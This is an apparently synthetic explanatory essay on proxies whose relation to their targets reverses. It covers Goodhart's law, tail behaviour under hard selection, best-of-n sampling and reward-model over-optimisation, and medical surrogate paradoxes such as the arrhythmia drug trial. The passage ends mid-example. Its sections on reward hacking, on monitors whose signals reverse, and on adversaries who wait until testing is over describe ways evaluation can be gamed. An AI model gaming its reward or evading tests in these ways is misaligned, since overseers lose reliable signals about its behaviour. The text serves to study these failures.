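# Proxies that reverse: when a sign of good outcomes becomes a sign of bad ones

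## What does it mean for a proxy to reverse?

Scientific preprints written without AI help are more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their prose is more complex. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this relationship reverses among preprints that show signs of drafting by a large language model, where more complex prose goes with a lower chance of publication.

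A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target, which is what they actually care about. In this example, the proxy is the complexity of prose and the target is scientific merit, which editors cannot observe directly. Publication is also only a proxy for merit, so the example compares one proxy with another. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. If the proxy and target are on the same scale, the discrepancy is the proxy minus the target.

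Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together across a set of cases. It runs from +1, where the cases lie exactly on a rising line, through 0, where there is no straight-line tendency, to −1, where they lie exactly on a falling line. A useful proxy has a positive correlation with its target. But the correlation may be quite different in another set of cases, or in part of the same set. It also doesn't show what would happen to one quantity if somebody raised the other.

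### Goodhart's law

The best-known remark about failing proxies came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply, which they hoped they could manage, to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975, many of these relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a throwaway line, with some limited evidence but no deeper analysis behind it.

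*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the idea with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births then restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the births happen anyway. The original correlation was real, but it depended on customs that people had no reason to keep once the policy changed.

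The wording most people know is from 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. (Target there means a goal that someone sets for the measure, which is nearly the reverse of its sense here.)

In both wordings, the relation collapses but does not change sign. If ring sales no longer predict births, they have collapsed as a proxy. They would reverse only if fewer ring sales predicted more births. A rule by the psychologist Donald Campbell comes closer to describing reversal. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), it says that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the process it should monitor. The second part is a claim about damage to the target. *On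 Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes the distinction explicit, calling the law "weak" where further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and "strong" where it does harm.

### Weakening and three kinds of reversal

A proxy weakens when its correlation with the target shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. This is by far the more ordinary fate, and a little algebra shows why. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy M as the target G plus a discrepancy ξ. If the discrepancy is independent of the target, the correlation over all cases is

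ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²),

where ε² is the variance (a measure of spread) of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the target. With equal variances ρ is about 0.71. With a discrepancy 99 times as variable as the target it is 0.1. However much noise one adds, ρ never reaches zero, let alone goes below it.

For the sign to flip over a whole population, the discrepancy must grow as the target gets worse, on average by more than one unit for every unit the target loses. For the preprints, this would mean that weaker papers get so much more polish than stronger ones that they look better.

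"Reversal" can mean three things. In a reversal across cases, higher proxy readings go with worse targets in the population after some change. The preprints are an example, but Kusumegi and colleagues show the reversal within the AI-assisted group. Whether it holds for all preprints together depends on how many are AI-assisted.

A reversal among the selected occurs when someone chooses a group for its high proxy readings and, within that group, higher readings go with worse outcomes. This pattern may be absent from the population the group came from.

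A reversal of effect happens when acting to raise the proxy lowers the target. To establish this, we have to compare outcomes with and without the action. No correlation can establish it, because it is a claim about what the action does.

These can differ, as a small example shows. The numbers below are invented. Six trainees sit a written test, and their employer cares about their skill on the job. The trainees then spend a month cramming for a second test, in hours they would otherwise have spent practising.

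| Trainee | Test score | Skill | Score after cramming | Skill after cramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| F | 8 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Across all six trainees, the correlation between score and skill is 0.77 both before and after the cramming, so there is no reversal across cases. On a shortlist of the top three scorers, the correlation is −1, which is a complete reversal among the selected. Cramming raises every trainee's score by two points and lowers their skill by one, which is a reversal of effect. An employer who checked only whether the test still predicts skill among the trainees would find that it does so as well as before.

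Whether an effect counts as reversed also depends on the baseline. In an example of Neth's, a world has an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty, its true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y stay at or below 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total of about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of 3 units of each, worth 6, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 of each, worth 4. From the second starting point, happiness can first rise to 4 while beauty stays at 2, for a total of 6. Gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness then uses up all the beauty. So "optimizing the proxy made things worse" can mean either worse than at the start or worse than at the best point along the way.

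### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant identify four ways that optimization breaks a proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. We can ask whether each one can make a proxy reverse, though they did not sort them on that basis.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Selecting the highest readings favors lucky errors as well as good cases, so the selected cases turn out less good than their readings suggested. Bell-curve noise can weaken a proxy this way but not reverse it, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's model the cases above the cutoff still have better target values on average than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if very large errors are common enough, the correlation between proxy and target can become negative within the selected group. Even then, if the noise is independent of the target, the group is on average no worse than the population it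 came from, because a better case is always at least as likely to clear the cutoff as a worse one.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high values of a proxy leads to cases where its old relation to the target no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Such a change can make a higher proxy value a sign of a worse outcome. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the target equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. If the second constant is much lower, crossing the threshold reduces the target by more than the earlier increase in the proxy had raised it, although a higher proxy value is still better on either side of the threshold.

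Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that was merely correlated with the target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The umbrella then stops being a sign of rain, but carrying it doesn't make rain less likely. For the proxy to reverse, the intervention must also harm the target in some other way, as the cramming did when it displaced practice.

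Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents, with aims of their own, who respond to the proxy. The stock example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras ended up higher than before. The cobra story is a reversal of effect, but adversaries can also cause a reversal across cases if those who do worst on the target have the most to gain from faking a good reading and so fake the hardest.

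*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online commentary on Garrabrant's original version of the list, argues that the regressional kind is not really Goodhart's law. It also says that the list gives little attention to several other kinds, many involving the relationship between someone who delegates a task and whoever carries it out. The regressional kind does differ from the others, at least on the question of sign.

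Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization pressure rises, meaning as selection or training moves behaviour further towards high proxy readings. They add that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over. If they are right, seeing a proxy weaken gradually under light pressure reveals only the effect of noise, and little about whether the proxy will reverse under heavy pressure.

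### Three proxies for the behaviour of AI systems

Developers of AI systems rely on proxies at several stages, and three of them matter most here.

Developers train a reward model to predict human approval, usually from many pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. They then use its score as the reward for training another model, which learns to produce answers that score highly. The score is the proxy, and the target is how good the answers really are.

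A monitor is a system that reads a model's actions, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an output) and scores how suspicious they are. The target is whether the model is actually misbehaving. A low score is supposed to be reassuring, so a monitor has reversed across cases when behaviour with lower scores is bad more often than behaviour with higher scores.

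A safety evaluation is a test used to predict whether a model will behave safely in use. Testers might give the model a task and a chance to break a rule, then count how often it breaks the rule. The test result is the proxy for how the model will act once people are using it.

Developers can check all three proxies against their targets only on an initial set of cases or kind of behaviour, known as the reference distribution. They then rely on the proxies outside it. With a reward model, training itself causes this shift, because it changes the behaviour that the model has to score.

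### The cost of trusting a reversed signal

Suppose the employer in the table, before any cramming, wants to hire one trainee from the shortlist of D, E and F. Hiring the top scorer means hiring F, whose skill is 6, while drawing lots would give an average skill of 7. If scores on the shortlist were merely unrelated to skill, hiring the top scorer would also give 7 on average, and the employer would lose only the effort of setting the test. Relying on a reversed proxy is consistently worse than choosing at random.

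The loss from a reversed proxy also grows with stricter selection. If the relation is a straight line with correlation ρ, a case whose proxy reading is k standard deviations above average has an expected target ρ × k standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). For a candidate two standard deviations above average on the proxy, the expected target is one standard deviation above average if ρ is 0.5, average if ρ is 0, and one below if ρ is −0.5. A wider search or a stricter bar raises k, which normally leads to a better choice but leads to a worse one when ρ is negative.

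However, a reversed signal, unlike a dead one, still carries information. An employer who knew about the flip could hire the lowest scorer on the shortlist, D, and get a skill of 8. So most of the damage happens between the flip and its discovery. That may be a long time, because the score can be higher than ever. In the table, the average score rises from 5.5 to 7.5 over the month of cramming, while average skill, which the employer can't easily see, falls from 5.5 to 4.5.

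## When does selecting hard on a proxy turn it against the target?

An employer who shortlists the top tenth of applicants by test score relies on the test more heavily than one who shortlists the top half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens to a proxy as this kind of selection gets stricter. Their proxy M is the target G plus a discrepancy ξ. They keep only the fraction α of cases with the highest values of M, and let α shrink towards zero. If the correlation between M and G is negative among the remaining cases, the proxy has reversed within that group. The average of G among those cases shows whether the stricter selection helped.

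### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

Suppose first that the discrepancy is independent of the target, so that good and bad cases are equally prone to errors of every size. The effect of selecting hard then depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how fast errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution (bell curve) has a light tail, so errors of six standard deviations almost never occur. A power law has a heavy tail. For example, if the density of errors of size x is proportional to x^−4, errors larger than 2x are one-eighth as common as errors larger than x, however large x is.

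To score at least 2 on the proxy, a good case with a target value of 1 needs an error of at least 1, and a poor case with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 2. If both pass, which one tends to score higher depends on how far errors above a given minimum tend to exceed it.

| Discrepancy | Average overshoot beyond 1 | Average overshoot beyond 2 | Average reading, good case | Average reading, poor case |
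|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 2.53 | 2.37 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Power law, density x^−4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

Among cases that pass a cutoff on the proxy, a good case still scores higher on average than a poor one if the errors are normal. If the errors are exponential, the two score the same on average, because errors exceed the minimum needed to pass by the same average amount, whatever that minimum is. If the errors follow a power law, the average excess grows in proportion to the minimum. A poor case needs a very large error to pass, so it tends to exceed the cutoff by more and scores higher on average than the good case.

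If the density is proportional to x^−β, the average overshoot beyond x is x/(β − 2). A case with target g that clears a high bar m therefore has an expected reading of m + (m − g)/(β − 2). This falls as g rises, so the relationship between the reading and the target becomes negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when target and discrepancy are both normal, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. A correlation of 0.9 over all cases falls to 0.54 among the top 1 per cent and 0.36 among the top one in a million. The average target keeps rising, to 2.4 standard deviations above the overall mean in the first group and 4.5 in the second. With an exponential discrepancy and a target bounded between 0 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some level of strictness, and the average target stops changing.

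With a power-law discrepancy and the same bounded target, the correlation among the selected cases becomes negative. It can fall to about −0.5, even for a proxy whose correlation over all cases is close to 1. With still stricter selection, it gradually returns to zero, because the few remaining cases were selected for their very large discrepancies and their target values are close to a random draw.

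The next table compares the average target under the three kinds of discrepancy. In each column the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation over all cases is 0.9. The power law has β = 4.

| Cases kept | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 25% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Top 12% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
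| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The three columns are indistinguishable at the top 25 per cent, and the power law still looks as good as the normal at the top 12 per cent. An employer who tried the test at that cutoff and found it excellent would have no warning of what happens at the top 1 per cent.

The last column heads back to 0.50, the average with no selection, and goes no lower, as with any independent discrepancy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay on the same problem, calls this outcome catastrophic. Whether the word fits depends on the starting point. In the discussion of the essay, one of its authors points out that developers first train a language model on text and then train it to behave well. It is a bad result if the second stage doesn't improve the model's behavior, even though nothing got worse.

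### How strict is too strict?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If the correlation over all cases is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than about

α = √(ρ^−2 − 1)

can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, supports keeping only about the top 49 per cent. One of 0.99 supports keeping the top 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, one would need a correlation of 0.99995.

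These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they err on the side of caution. In the power-law column above, we would stop at about the top half under the rule, but the correlation among the selected cases reaches zero only at about the top quarter, and the average target keeps rising until about the top 12 per cent. The rule is far too strict for normal discrepancies, where the correlation remains substantial as long as the selected fraction α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the discrepancy's standard deviation divided by the target's. With a ρ of 0.99, that allows selecting one case in 50 billion. The same overall correlation can therefore mean stopping at one case in seven or hardly ever stopping, and we can't know which without knowing the tail of the discrepancy's distribution.

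The tail of the target matters too. If exceptionally good cases are more common than exceptionally large discrepancies between proxy and target, the highest proxy readings mostly belong to exceptionally good cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both the target and the discrepancy follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases approaches 1 as selection tightens. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may require very strict selection. In an example they plot, it turns negative at around the top one in four million.

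In the power-law column, the correlation turns negative while the average target is still rising, because a few cases with huge errors can dominate a correlation but are too few to pull down an average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the correlation among the selected cases is negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the correlation as only a first check and judge the law's strength by the expected value of the target. A case can therefore be strong by the first definition at a level of selection where it isn't yet strong by the second.

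A common form of hard selection in AI is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this procedure when the target is bounded and the error in the score is independent of it. As n grows, the winner's average target value rises to the maximum if the error is normal, levels off if the error has an exponential tail, and returns to the average without selection if the tail is heavy.

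They also ran simulations with errors from the Student t family, whose tails get lighter as the degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the average target peaked and then declined before n reached 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although the tail is formally heavy and the average must eventually decline. A heavy tail can therefore be harmless at any number of answers a developer would pay for.

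El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations suggested that when the discrepancy is log-normal (the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve), the average target rises, falls and then rises again as selection tightens. They warned that the calculations might be unreliable and left the question open. Gui and colleagues prove that log-normal error is among the heavy-tailed errors for which the average target approaches the unselected average under extreme selection, so a second rise, if it is real, can't last.

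### When errors favour the worst cases

Selection can push the target below its starting point only if the discrepancy between the proxy and the target depends on the target. In their last theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the target has no lower limit. The discrepancy looks well behaved by the usual checks because its average is zero and its variance is the same at every value of the target. Only its tail changes, getting slightly heavier as the target gets worse. Very high proxy readings then come mostly from very bad cases, so the average target value falls without limit as selection tightens.

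An analyst who plotted the errors against the target and compared their averages and variances at each level of the target would find nothing wrong. But the theorem shows only that such a case is possible, and the construction is artificial. Simpler kinds of dependence probably matter more in practice, and some of them don't require heavy tails.

Gui and colleagues consider normally distributed proxy error whose spread varies with the target. As n grows, best-of-n selection settles on the answers whose errors vary most, even if those are the worst answers. In simulations where the spread grew as quality fell, average quality had clearly declined by n = 512 in four of six configurations, and in the one with the largest decline, it fell below that of a random pick. The proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 in one of the failing configurations.

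Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look at questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n gets a question right only when the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves, that right answers have the higher average, and that wrong answers have the larger spread. For small n the difference in averages dominates and accuracy improves. For large n the difference in spread dominates and accuracy falls towards zero. The crossover is at roughly

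n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

The exponential makes the crossover, n*, very sensitive to the standard deviations. If right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Two reward models with crossovers this far apart could look nearly identical in an ordinary test.

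Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence, and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when target and discrepancy both have light tails. That can't hold for every form of dependence, given what Gui and colleagues and Yano and colleagues show for normal errors with unequal spreads. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a light-tailed target and a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization sets in faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. Once errors depend on the target, the weight of the tail is not enough to judge the risk of over-optimization reliably, and one also has to know which cases have the large errors.

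### A worked example with three answers

Training a model on a reward is a softer form of selection than discarding every answer below a cutoff. It makes high-reward answers more frequent and low-reward answers less frequent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty: multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescale the results to add up to 1. λ is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller λ means more optimization pressure.

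Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a question. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Original share | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward model correctly scores A above B. Its one serious mistake is giving a high reward to C, a bad answer that is rare. The correlation between reward and quality is about +0.48 over the original distribution. Training with different values of λ gives the following results.

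| λ | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.02 | 0.508 | 0.737 | +0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.536 | 0.751 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.588 | 0.734 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.712 | 0.544 | −0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.882 | 0.146 | −0.99 |

Light training improves quality a little, mainly by shifting answers from B to A. Heavier training shifts them to C. By λ = 0.05 the model gives answer C 94 per cent of the time, and the correlation between reward and quality is almost perfectly negative. This is a reversal across cases, because it holds across all the trained model's answers. It is also a reversal of effect, because average reward rises at every step, yet average quality ends up at 0.146, far below the untrained model's 0.737.

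In the row for λ = 0.2, the correlation has already changed sign, and any further training does harm. Yet average quality is almost exactly where it began, so a developer comparing the model before and after training would conclude that training had made no difference.

For this kind of training, the rate at which average quality changes as optimization pressure (1/λ) increases exactly equals the covariance of reward and quality among the model's current answers. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so average quality rises while the correlation is positive and peaks where it crosses zero, which here is at a λ of about 0.37 and a quality of 0.752. The correlation among the original model's answers determines only whether average quality rises or falls at first.

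Checking a small sample of answers before training could easily miss the problem. C makes up 2 per cent of the original answers, so a random sample of 30 has a 55 per cent chance of containing no C's. Such a sample would contain only A's and B's, for which reward and quality are perfectly correlated.

Gans describes the general pattern by splitting the reward into true quality and a spurious feature that people happened to reward. As λ shrinks, the spurious part can come to dominate. The KL penalty does not rule this out, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed error in the reward.

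### Must a broken proxy fail downwards?

Answer C is bad in this example by assumption. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has objected that discussions of Goodhart's law often assume without argument that when a proxy and a target diverge, the target does worse than the proxy suggests. The target might instead do better, which he calls the reverse Goodhart problem.

He argues algebraically that for every proxy and target that go wrong, there is another pair that goes better than expected by the same amount. Let U be the proxy and V a target that is about equal to U under familiar conditions but collapses when someone pushes U very high. Now define a different target, V′ = 2U − V. Under familiar conditions, V′ is also about equal to U, but where V falls below U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount.

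The mirror-image qualities of answers A, B and C are 0.3, 0.2 and 1.7. The rewards are the same, and the errors are the same size with opposite signs. Training produces exactly the same model, but it now gives the best answer 94 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the rewards alone which of the two worlds we are in.

One of Armstrong's more natural examples is someone who wants the highest total welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person. The proxy is more cautious than the target, and large gains in the proxy may understate the gains in the target. He concludes that anyone who expects harm must know something specific about the target and the proxy.

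One reply is that we should expect two quantities to be unrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be related. A powerful optimizer goes far outside the range of situations in which people saw the proxy and target agree, and agreement inside that range is no reason to expect it outside. The target should then drift back to its average. This is a decent argument for expecting a proxy to stop being informative about the target, but it doesn't show that the proxy will reverse unless the average situation outside that range is much worse than where we started. That may well be true for human welfare, because most ways of rearranging the world would be bad for the people in it.

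Another reply is that the algebra is right but the upward case probably doesn't come up much. Pushing one thing very high usually means giving up something else, even if only effort. People also don't need protection from an unexpectedly good outcome. The point about giving things up seems to me the stronger one, and it provides the specific knowledge that Armstrong asks for. When resources are limited and the proxy leaves out things that matter, as in the earlier example of a world that maximizes happiness and loses all its beauty, there is a definite reason for the error to point downwards. His objection still holds where nothing competes with the proxy.

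### What is known about tails in real systems

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are common wherever an algorithm changes the environment it works in. They simulate a recommender system whose user comes to prefer whatever the system has been showing. The designers' measure of satisfaction is right about the user's tastes but underestimates how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the version that scores highest on the measure has a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The discrepancy between the measure and true satisfaction appears to have a heavy tail. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, which is fair, since they chose its parameters.

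Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, and a training objective leaves many of their dimensions unconstrained, so the objective can diverge from the true goal in many ways. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of this discrepancy or locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. Maier et al. conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

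The second half of this argument supports caution more than it supports the claim about defaults. Not knowing how heavy the tail is is a reason to leave a margin of safety, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. For some tasks, people can also check the highest-scoring answers directly.

Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using existing sets of 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were right less often than answers in general. All six were on the same set of programming problems, and there were none on the other four tasks, which included mathematics and science questions.

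Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, which is the condition for an eventual reversal if the scores follow bell curves. This is compatible with the previous finding because, by the formula for n*, the condition can hold while the crossover lies in the thousands, where a set of 32 answers would never reveal it.

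Checking answers takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to judge the danger from the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method that estimates how heavy the tail is for each question, using the Hill estimator, a standard tool that uses only the most extreme values in a sample. Choosing how many values to include is difficult because the estimate is noisy with too few and reflects the middle of the distribution as well as the tail with too many.

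A more basic difficulty is that the tail of the scores is different from the tail of the discrepancy. Whether a heavy tail of scores is a good sign depends on whether the answers in it are right. Gui and colleagues tested a simpler score-only measure of tail spread as a predictor of where limiting n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached only 0.355. A measure based on checked answers with the highest scores reached 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972.

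Checking a sample of answers can miss defects at the highest scores. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-n selection until n approaches 1/δ. Checking 32 answers per question can therefore reveal a defect in about the top 3 per cent, but a developer who then selects the best of 1,000 is relying on a part of the tail that nobody has examined.

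## Why can improving a good indicator harm what it indicates?

Choosing applicants by their test scores does not change their skill, but prescribing a drug to improve a test result changes the patient, and the drug may affect more than that result. Statisticians call this an intervention, which means setting a quantity instead of merely observing it. An intervention can make improvements in a good proxy go with worse outcomes, even if nobody selects for extreme readings and large errors are rare.

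The best-documented cases come from medicine. Trials that wait for patients to recover or die are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a surrogate, an early or cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome. In a surrogate paradox, better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, and a treatment improves the surrogate but makes outcomes worse.

A comparison of treated and untreated patients has to be fair to reveal a drug's effect. If doctors give the drug mainly to their sickest patients, the treated group may die more often even though the drug helps. Sickness is then a confounder, meaning it affects both treatment and survival and so distorts the relation between them. Randomization solves this problem by letting chance decide who gets the drug.

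### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack develop extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. These survivors have a higher risk of sudden death, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats should therefore reduce the risk. They wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. A few doubters wanted to test the drugs against a placebo (an inert pill), but many of their colleagues thought a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious.

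A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. It was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality, according to a copy of the main trial's registry entry on Veeva, a commercial database.

The main trial, which began in 1987, enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Their average age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Doctors first tried the patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether one of these drugs would suppress the extra beats. This worked in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75 per cent. Only those patients went on to the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. So, judged by the surrogate, the treatment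 had already succeeded in everyone in the comparison.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. The final analysis came out in 1991, and NEJM Journal Watch summarized its totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary report: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
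| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **Final analysis: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Death from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Death from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Death from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. In the final figures, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. Pratt and Moye point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the result was especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia.

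A doctor treating such patients would have had little chance of noticing the harm, because fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo. The final analysis did not establish how the drugs killed people.

The surrogate looked good even within the trial data. Across this trial and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for heart function, medical history and other known differences narrowed the gap to about a third. Healthier hearts probably respond more readily to the drugs and also keep going for longer. Without a placebo group, the gap would have looked like good evidence that suppression saves lives.

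The successor trial tested moricizine alone. Its organizers changed the entry rules to enroll patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who presumably had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that this trial also ended early, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. Encainide and moricizine later left the market, according to Wiki Journal Club. Flecainide is still in use, with a boxed warning about patients who have had a heart attack and have a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have since applied the first trial's result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial did not cover.

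Estimates of the deaths caused by the drugs vary widely. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, put the number in the thousands, while Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat a figure of more than 50,000 for flecainide alone. Nobody could have counted these deaths one by one, because doctors already feared that such patients would die suddenly.

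### Later drugs

Hormone therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. This was long part of the reason doctors expected the therapy to protect women's hearts. The Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial in 16,608 American women, tested a combination of oestrogen and progestin, which lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by about 13 per cent relative to placebo. But in the results reported in 2002, the rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths was 37 per 10,000 women a year on the hormones and 30 on placebo. A difference this size could partly be chance, so the case for a reversal is weaker than with the arrhythmia drugs, but it is much clearer that the expected protection did not appear.

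Sometimes a surrogate works as intended. US regulators gave early approval to imatinib, a drug for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, because of its effects on patients' blood counts and on the abnormal chromosome in their blood cells. Longer studies found that it improved survival, as Hsiao and Parast recount. This surrogate was very close to the disease, since the tests detect the abnormal cells that make up the leukaemia.

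*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two other drugs with different results. Regulators approved Jardiance for diabetes because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a study showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. That doesn't prove that the lower glucose prevented the deaths, because a drug's other effects can help as well as harm. Regulators approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain, but according to the paper it made no difference to how patients fared, so the surrogate failed without reversing.

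### A side path that does harm

A small linear model shows how a surrogate paradox can arise. Chance assigns half the patients to a treatment (T = 1) and half to no treatment (T = 0). Each patient also has some level of underlying health, U, which nobody measures and which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The surrogate S and the outcome Y, both better when higher, are

S = T + U

Y = 0.5S − 0.8T + U.

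The treatment raises the surrogate S by 1, and each unit of S adds 0.5 to the outcome Y, so the treatment raises Y by 0.5 through S. It also lowers Y by 0.8 through a harm that bypasses S, such as a toxic effect. The net effect on Y is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

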